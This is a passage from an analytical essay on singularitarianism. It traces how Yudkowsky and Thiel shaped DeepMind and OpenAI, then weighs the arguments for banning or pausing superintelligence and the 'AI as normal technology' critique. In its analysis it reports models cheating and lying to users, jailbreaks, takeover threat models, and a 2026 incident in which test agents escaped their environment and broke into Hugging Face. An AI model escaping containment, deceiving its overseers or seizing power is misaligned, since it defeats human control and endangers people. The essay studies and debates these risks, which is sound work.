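Some recent researchers have stopped looking for a final answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that it is unhelpful to think humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner but doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) keeps only some of the extrapolation's assumptions, such as accuracy and competence, and adds honesty and lawfulness as limits that no predicted wish may override.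 Without such limits, an AI would tell a kindly lie if it decided that idealised humans would approve.

These ideas are easier to apply to the AI systems people use now than to Yudkowsky's original problem of what to do with one system powerful enough to decide everyone's future.

### From the Singularity Summits to the companies

Yudkowsky's institute never built a superintelligence, but it did bring people together. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began funding it in 2005. In 2006 Thiel, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, describes how the Summit grew over the next six years into a prominent forum for futurists, transhumanists, Extropians and AI researchers. At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own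 name to Singularity University, and the following month it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. That funder was Thiel, and Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* adds that Yudkowsky had also inspired one of the founders. Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Sam Altman, and Hagey counts these conversations among the origins of OpenAI. Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it.

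Altman gave his reason in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, saying that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, promising to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The rival that justified founding it was DeepMind, another company with a link to Yudkowsky, which Google had bought in 2014.

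The same reasoning soon led people to found more companies. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. The company describes this as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who concentrate on safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both its leaders left. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. He said the company would make nothing else until it had a safe superintelligence, to avoid the usual commercial pressures. Of these companies, it began with the plan closest to the institute's in 2001.

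In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the takeoff had begun and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. The singularity he described was smoother than Good's or Vinge's, a series of astonishing advances that people quickly come to treat as routine. He proposed first solving alignment, which he defined as getting AI to act on what people collectively want in the long run, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

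The first half of that plan sounds much like coherent extrapolated volition. The second half fits badly with the argument for being first, because if everyone soon has a superintelligence, the first builder has no lasting advantage. Altman would then need another reason to lead, such as setting an example for later builders.

### Did careful builders start the race?

People who feared a reckless race to superintelligence helped fund and inspire some of the first companies to enter it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky and Thiel, who created the Summit with Kurzweil, have since fallen out over the results. Yudkowsky's institute now campaigns for an international halt, while the New Statesman (2025) quotes Thiel as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

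Hagey credits their relationship with launching the AI revolution. She makes a good case that it had influence, through money, an introduction and talk about a rival's progress. But we can't tell from this what would have happened without it. DeepMind's founders might have met Thiel some other way, or persuaded another investor. Altman's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, since he was talking about a critic of his own company and had some reason to spread the responsibility.

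The usual reply to the charge is that others would have built these systems anyway. Many of the important advances came from people whose work didn't depend on the institute. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto showed that neural networks trained on graphics chips recognised images far better than rival methods. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Large technology companies also had plenty of commercial reasons to pursue AI. Someone would very likely be trying to build very capable AI today even if Yudkowsky had taken up some other cause.

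But the reply gives much stronger evidence that someone would have built these systems than that they would have built them as soon, and a small difference in timing could outweigh the benefit of having careful people in the race. Suppose that if the careful group stays out, the other builders will launch a superintelligence with a 50% chance of disaster. If the group joins, it has a 20% chance of finishing first, and its own system, even built in a hurry, would carry a 30% risk. If joining changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall from 50% to 46%.

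Suppose that the added competition brings the launch forward by a year, and that a year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The others would launch at a risk of about 56% instead of 50%. The overall risk would be slightly over 50%, so the careful group would have done better to stay out. If it had a better chance of winning or a much safer design, its entry could lower the overall risk even if it brought the launch forward by more than a year.

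Another problem with the argument is that each new group can reuse it. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AI to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Sutskever later left OpenAI too. Each group could sincerely believe it was more careful than the last, but each added another competitor. Yudkowsky's remark about surviving ten leading projects but not a hundred should worry anyone considering starting another.

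Old correspondence and company accounts may contain some of the evidence that could settle the matter. If other investors were ready to fund DeepMind when Thiel did, his introduction to the founders made little difference to its start. If Google was already planning to spend heavily on language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it probably needed no push from OpenAI. A sharp change of plan in the following weeks would suggest that ChatGPT did influence it. If unconnected laboratories often reached the same result within a few months of each other, and had begun the work before seeing each other's results, that would suggest that removing any one of them would have delayed the field very little.

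None of this would show whether the careful builders are more careful. To find out, one would have to look at what they do when caution puts them at a disadvantage, such as whether they delay a release while a rival is ahead, or keep funding safety research when they need the computing power for products. OpenAI's Superalignment team is one discouraging case, since the company closed it less than a year into a four-year programme. Anthropic then hired Jan Leike, the team's other leader, to continue the same kind of work, so the episode also gives some support to the argument for having several careful builders.

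## The view that superintelligence should be slowed or banned

Careful developers have a reason to build superintelligence first only if they can make theirs safe before a careless developer finishes one. By 2023 Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, no longer believed anyone could do this in time, and it now campaigns for a worldwide halt. Others, including the heads of some leading AI companies, want a way to slow development without stopping it.

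### How the institute changed course

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its priorities the year before. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development "for a very long time". Both reasons were necessary, because pessimism about alignment would not justify pursuing a treaty if there were no hope of getting one.

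The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the aim as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, and wrote that nothing less would save humanity from a misaligned superintelligence. Some alignment research continued, though a staff member described it as "much less than before" in a comment on a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to persuading governments and the public.

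### The argument that everyone would die

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, a condition the title omits. A safe superintelligence might still be possible one day with other methods.

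Four of their colleagues at the institute drafted a treaty to prevent this outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also summarises the reasoning behind the treaty, which depends on five premises.

**Developers cannot choose an AI's goals.** A modern AI's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic training process rather than by hand. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody can adjust the weights to give the system a particular goal, or be sure how it will act in situations unlike its training. One objection is that people safely use many things they understand mainly through testing, including some medicines. But to test how a superintelligence acts when it can overpower everyone, a developer would first have to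 let it gain that ability.

**Training will produce the wrong goals.** Today's models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to their users, although their developers try hard to prevent it. Scher and colleagues also mention jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. Jailbreaks are weaker evidence, since a jailbroken model is often just doing what its user asked. Even the cheating may be more like a bad habit than a goal the model would pursue at humanity's expense. It shows that training doesn't reliably produce the behavior developers want, but not how serious the failures would be in a far more capable system.

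**A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.** It might do so deliberately, to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Critics can reply that strong defences, or other AIs, might prevent one system from taking over. Scher and colleagues answer that attacking can take far fewer resources than defending, perhaps with biological weapons, and that even a good defence may arrive too late. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that every defence would fail. For everyone to die, the system would also have to be almost completely indifferent to people, because even slight concern might lead it to leave them the Earth.

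**Alignment research will not finish in time.** The main alternative is to have AI do the research, which was the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team and is a focus at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be too dangerous to rely on. Their objection fails if some system is capable enough to help and is either aligned or safe to use with safeguards. They think such a system is unlikely but argue the point only briefly, and they acknowledge that they don't fully defend their claim that alignment is off track.

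Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so engineers could not learn from these failures as they usually learn from accidents. Someone who expects gradual progress can reply that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people survive, but those earlier failures will help engineers only if stronger systems go wrong in similar ways.

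Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the previous ones are true, should put the chance of extinction at about 59%. If she gives each premise 63%, the chance of extinction falls to about 10%. To be nearly certain of extinction, she would have to be nearly certain of all five premises, and the evidence above doesn't justify that.

Scher and colleagues don't rely on near-certainty. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they argue that governments would never accept such a risk from nuclear power. (In one survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so most gave less.)

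But a 10% risk may not justify the halt they propose, which could last decades. If superintelligence would end death from disease and ageing, about 0.67% of the people now alive would die for each year it is delayed. After about fifteen years, a halt would have led to as many deaths among them as it could prevent by removing a 10% risk. Anyone defending a longer halt has to think the risk is higher, care about future generations, or doubt that superintelligence would save so many people.

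### What a ban would forbid

A ban would stop development until people are satisfied that it is safe, while a slowdown would let development continue but give people some control over how fast it goes.

The best-known call for a ban appeared in October 2025. The signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and they would lift it only when two conditions are met:

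- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

The signers are an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That suggests wide sympathy, although agreeing with a statement in a poll requires no commitment.

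The statement doesn't specify where developers must stop. Since nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, a company could keep making its models more capable while sincerely believing that the next one would not be superintelligent.

Scher and colleagues deal with this by drawing the line far below superintelligence. Their draft treaty limits the total number of calculations that developers may use to train a model:

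| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would therefore forbid training another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would track the specialised chips that AI training requires. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic training rate of 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second each, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one.

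Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. At first, inspectors would have physical access to the monitored facilities to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could independently verify the other's compliance.

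The draft treaty would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, because better algorithms reduce the computing that training requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that takes 10²⁴ calculations today. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

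Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse powers like these. They answer that extinction would be worse than surveillance, and that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence and therefore everyone else. The second answer is weaker, because this could happen only if somebody succeeded in aligning a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely.

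Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence would lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success spanning several years and agreed on methods for aligning a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it.

### The case for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported that the letter asked Washington for a way to slow AI and had 1,134 signatories at launch. Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

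The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter were asking for preparations, and not for anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This was less than the headlines suggested. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (Reece, 2026). They said the world "lacks" the means to control the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

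Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why people who run AI companies would ask the government to slow them down. No company thinks it can slow down alone. If one did, its rivals would continue and the world would be little safer. The same people joined the race because they expected others to build superintelligence anyway, so in their letter they are partly asking for help with a problem they made worse by joining.

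Amodei went further that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the companies' commitments as a proposed slowdown, but evaluators slow development only if someone acts on their findings.

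Supporters of a ban think it is a mistake to prepare now and stop later. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive measures. Chips also become harder to track as they spread. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that stopping now immediately gives up the benefits of better AI, and that researchers may learn more about safety from more capable systems. Bostrom's plan to race to AGI and then pause depends on the second point. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would recognise the right moment to stop and still be able to do so.

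Some AI systems became unavailable in 2026 because of government limits on who could use them. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials decided that the model had similar capabilities. These cases show that a government can make leading companies withhold a product. The kind of slowdown Amodei wants would also have to cover the training of new models, which a company can continue while its existing ones are unavailable.

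### What governments have done

President Trump has refused to slow down and opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also says it needs watching. His administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence". He declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), but he was encouraging states to welcome the industry and didn't necessarily mean minds that far surpass human ones. The new name makes a ban on superintelligence harder to discuss because, in Washington, it now sounds like a ban on all AI.

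His administration prefers voluntary controls. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that has no legal force. Officials met them again on 3 December to set deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. By the end of December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will monitor their alignment. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. A company could meet all these deadlines without slowing its AI development.

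Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the task force told AI companies to report incidents. Its official purpose, in Trump's words, is to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

The United States and China have discussed narrower matters than a halt. In mid-September, Forlini (2026) reported that experts did not expect Trump and Xi to agree to a slowdown, despite appeals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about it, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

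Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. According to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). A rule about who makes military decisions would still let both countries develop AI as fast as they can.

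A few American politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats had just won majorities in Congress, but a ban would need much more than one member's support to pass, and Trump could veto it.

### Can a ban bind everyone?

Vinge argued in 1993 that banning superintelligence only ensures that somebody else builds it first. Scher and colleagues largely agree about partial bans. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore need to show that a ban could cover everyone.

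They rely first on the scarcity of chips. Vinge expected computing power to become cheap and plentiful, but training the most capable models still takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. Governments already use this scarcity to restrict their rivals. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

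Such restrictions may eventually defeat this part of the plan. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own supply chain, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A second supply chain would be harder to monitor, especially if its owners had built it to escape foreign control. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips needed, and a completely different approach to AI might need very few. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would not hold up against such an approach.

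Inspections would let countries verify compliance instead of trusting each other's promises, but inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet but may in the future. Their model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea got them after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single failure of the AI treaty would kill everyone.

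Finally, everyone has an interest in staying alive, so nobody gains by being first to build something that kills its builder. If governments believe this, it is the best reply to Vinge, who assumed that automation gives its owner an advantage. Whether the reply works also depends on how large they think the risk is.

Suppose a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 100, a halt that everyone observes at 80, losing the race at 20 and extinction at zero. It could secretly break the halt and be sure of winning, unless the superintelligence killed everyone. If it puts that risk at 30%, cheating is worth 70, so it prefers to keep the halt as long as it trusts the other side to do the same. Inspections can provide that trust. If it puts the risk at 10%, cheating is worth 90, so it will cheat unless it expects to be caught and punished heavily enough to deter it.

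A 10% risk, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable, may therefore be too low for shared interest alone to hold their coalition together. They would add sanctions and, if those failed, other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could presumably include sabotage or force. Such threats are more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. Both governments would probably have to be much more frightened than they are now before they agreed to the treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't yet exist. They suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency, and adding restrictions later.

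### Is this still singularitarianism?

Many people who want a ban are singularitarians by David Wood's broad definition. They believe more strongly in steering than Vinge or Worley did, since both writers thought nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible.

Most supporters of a ban are not Singularitarians by Yudkowsky's 2000 definition, because a ban lowers the chance of a singularity, at least while it lasts. Oddly, the definition could include someone who expected superintelligence to exterminate humanity and worked to build it anyway, but exclude someone who wanted to wait until it was safe.

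The treaty also reverses Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression, under which he opposed even a ban on nanotechnology. His institute now proposes international controls on AI chips and AI research. But Nonsuppression described how singularitarians tended to behave, so someone could break it and still be a singularitarian. Yudkowsky had justified the principle by arguing that suppression would drive the work underground, a problem the treaty's inspections are supposed to solve.

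Some supporters of a ban have no connection with singularitarianism. Scher and colleagues point out that someone might support a halt because of mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful AI, without worrying about misalignment. Such a person need not expect superintelligence within decades or want it ever to exist. The institute still hopes that people will eventually build it safely, so it could one day argue for lifting the ban while some of its allies argue for keeping it.

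## The views that no singularity is coming and that the belief is a faith

Supporters of a ban want to prevent superintelligence because they think it could arrive soon. Other critics of the AI companies think it isn't coming, and they tend to offer both a forecast and an explanation of why people believe in the singularity. The forecast is that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that no single event will divide history into before and after. The explanation is usually that the belief serves people as a religion, an ideology or a sales pitch. Singularitarians are wrong if the forecast is right, but a superintelligence could still arrive in 2035 even if the explanation is entirely correct.

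### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for the forecast that no singularity is coming. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, as the median outcome and not a certainty, that AI will remain a tool under people's control and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI will be unimportant, since they call electricity and the internet normal too.

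They divide the progress of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often after firms, habits and laws have changed. Invention can be quick, but AI has most of its effects, good and bad, in the later stages, and each of those has its own speed limit.

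Electricity is the standard example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners got little out of electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and organised their workers.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly recognising cases that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still ran on statistical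 methods that are decades old. Even where mistakes do little harm, people who try AI may use it very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Some kinds of learning are also slow by nature. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

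How well these cases predict the effects of more capable AI depends on what caused the delays. If electrification was slow mainly because people had to work out how to run an electric factory, an AI that could do that thinking could shorten the process considerably. It would do less to speed up pouring concrete, retraining staff or passing a law. So the history is fairly strong evidence that a breakthrough won't transform the economy within a year, but weaker evidence that the change will take forty years again.

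### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that many accounts of the intelligence explosion put animals, people and future machines on one scale of intelligence, with the machines far above the rest. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. AI adds to that power as earlier tools did. They conclude that there is no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI.

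Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, goes further on his website, The Technium, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. That doesn't follow, because athletic ability has many dimensions too, and an Olympic decathlete will still beat a five-year-old at all ten events.

The comparison between an AI and people using AI has a different weakness. It assumes the AI is on their side. If the AI is pursuing something else, people have to oppose it with whatever other tools they have. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few important tasks are like chess, and the comparison depends heavily on whether they are right.

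Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what decides an election is chance and good forecasters are already near the limit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected that evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with tools, not unaided brains. They argue that better polls, training and software improve human forecasters, and that AI will improve them too. They claim that enormous amounts of calculation add little to a forecast, so a trained team with simple tools can get nearly everything out of the data. Anyone can test this claim by scoring AI and human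 teams on the same questions.

The other prediction is that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI could out-argue champion debaters, or raise more for charity than professional fundraisers, without refuting this, because changing their minds does people no harm and they often give to charity willingly. The requirement that people act against their own interests also makes the prediction hard to test, since no ethics committee would let researchers talk volunteers into serious harm. A dangerous AI might not need this ability anyway, because it might only have to persuade one employee that helping it was in the employee's own interest.

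### Control without alignment

Most people who fear superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will gain power, and they try to ensure that it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent it from gaining power. They list methods that engineers already use on other systems: audits, monitoring, switches that halt a process when it passes a safety limit, and the rule that a program should have access only to what it needs. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

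They also think organisations routinely filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system like that would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important work.

One objection is that a clever enough system would behave well in the minor jobs while waiting for more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, while the model can't examine the developers' minds, and that better AI also helps to detect deception. Whether detection is enough depends on whether it improves faster than deception, and they don't measure either.

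They describe catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled the matter. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't favour doing nothing, because if the measurements had taken twenty years, it would have been well worth preparing for a collision in the meantime.

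### Resilience instead of a single event

Singularitarians of every kind prepare for one decisive event, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shocks and recover from them. They also reject policy based on a probability of extinction, because nobody has similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate one. This would rule out Bostrom's launch dates as well as many arguments for a ban. But a government can't avoid judging the risk by declining to estimate it. If it lets companies release powerful models for anyone to copy, it is acting as though the risk were low.

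Narayanan and Kapoor are candid that some policies help in one future and hurt in the other.

| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If a superintelligence could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Let anyone download and modify powerful models | Helps, by spreading power and arming defenders | Hurts, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model |
| Restrict powerful models to a few licensed developers | Hurts, by concentrating power and creating single points of failure | Helps, because governments have fewer developers to watch |
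| Require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, build early-warning systems | Helps | Helps |

They recommend the last row without reservation. They also cautiously recommend wide access to powerful models, while preparing to change course if AI development changes direction.

### What 2026 did to the case

Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers in September 2025 not to judge their view by the latest model. Many people had warmed to the view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. If a breakthrough were announced tomorrow, they wrote, it shouldn't count against their view either. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

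Narayanan and Kapoor applied this argument even to AI that improves itself, since it could not redesign its way past limits that lie outside it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. In August 2026 they published early evidence that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, which they list among their main essays in *At a glance*.

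So one has to look at AI's effects on the world, and in 2026 the economic evidence mostly supported their view. The journalist Derek Thompson, who called the original essay one of the best pieces of writing he had seen about AI, pointed out that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate. American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average.

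This is good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but much weaker evidence against a singularity. Skeptics would have expected fairly ordinary employment figures in 2026, but so would someone who expects a superintelligence in 2035, because she thinks the drastic change will come afterwards.

A more useful test would be something the two sides disagree about in advance. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports one. Narayanan apparently said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The result would depend on what counts as working. An assistant that books the right flight nineteen times in twenty is an impressive invention, but not yet a good product for the users whose flights it gets wrong.

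Thompson agreed about jobs but not about danger. He thought AI's threat to computer security and its possible use in making biological weapons might justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that restricting the best models would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. To gain more time, governments would have to control what people may publish and research. They recalled that the United States once restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. They would prefer that governments help schools, hospitals and power grids find their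 own security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biological material. They admit that governments have done little of this so far.

The most important part of the same reply is their concession that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they accept that AI might upset that balance for a while.

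The concession also applies to a superintelligence acting against its owners' wishes, which would not wait for anyone to adopt it either. Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly put everyone out of work, but hardly a reason to doubt that an AI could suddenly do great damage. To argue against sudden damage, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on the strength of the defences, about which they are hopeful but have much less historical evidence.

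An incident in July 2026 raised some doubt about this part of the case. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, but these agents did their damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the barriers around the agents were badly built and that engineers know how to build better ones. Even so, the filter they describe, in which a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before it gets major ones, protects people only if the system can't do serious harm during the trial.

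In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, an entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer who was not alarmed by the incident. Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist, so his disbelief does not rest on doubts about what machines can do. He calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people have absorbed from science fiction, and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is inexact, because several large companies are trying to build superintelligent AI.

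In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI will spread slowly but doubts that it will remain merely a tool. She suspects that the essay she is responding to is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. Critics of singularitarianism have long said that belief in the singularity is popular for the same reason.

### A rapture for nerds

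Many American Protestants believe in a rapture, when God will raise believers into immortal bodies. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod joked that the singularity was the rapture for nerds, and the phrase became popular. Several writers have made the comparison seriously, though they don't all draw the same conclusion.

In 2008, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He thought neuroscientists were nowhere near knowing how brains produce minds, so people who expected to copy or upload minds within decades must be moved by something besides evidence. He suggested it was a yearning for transcendence. His argument, like Paul Allen's complexity brake, counts mainly against routes to superintelligence that depend on understanding the brain.

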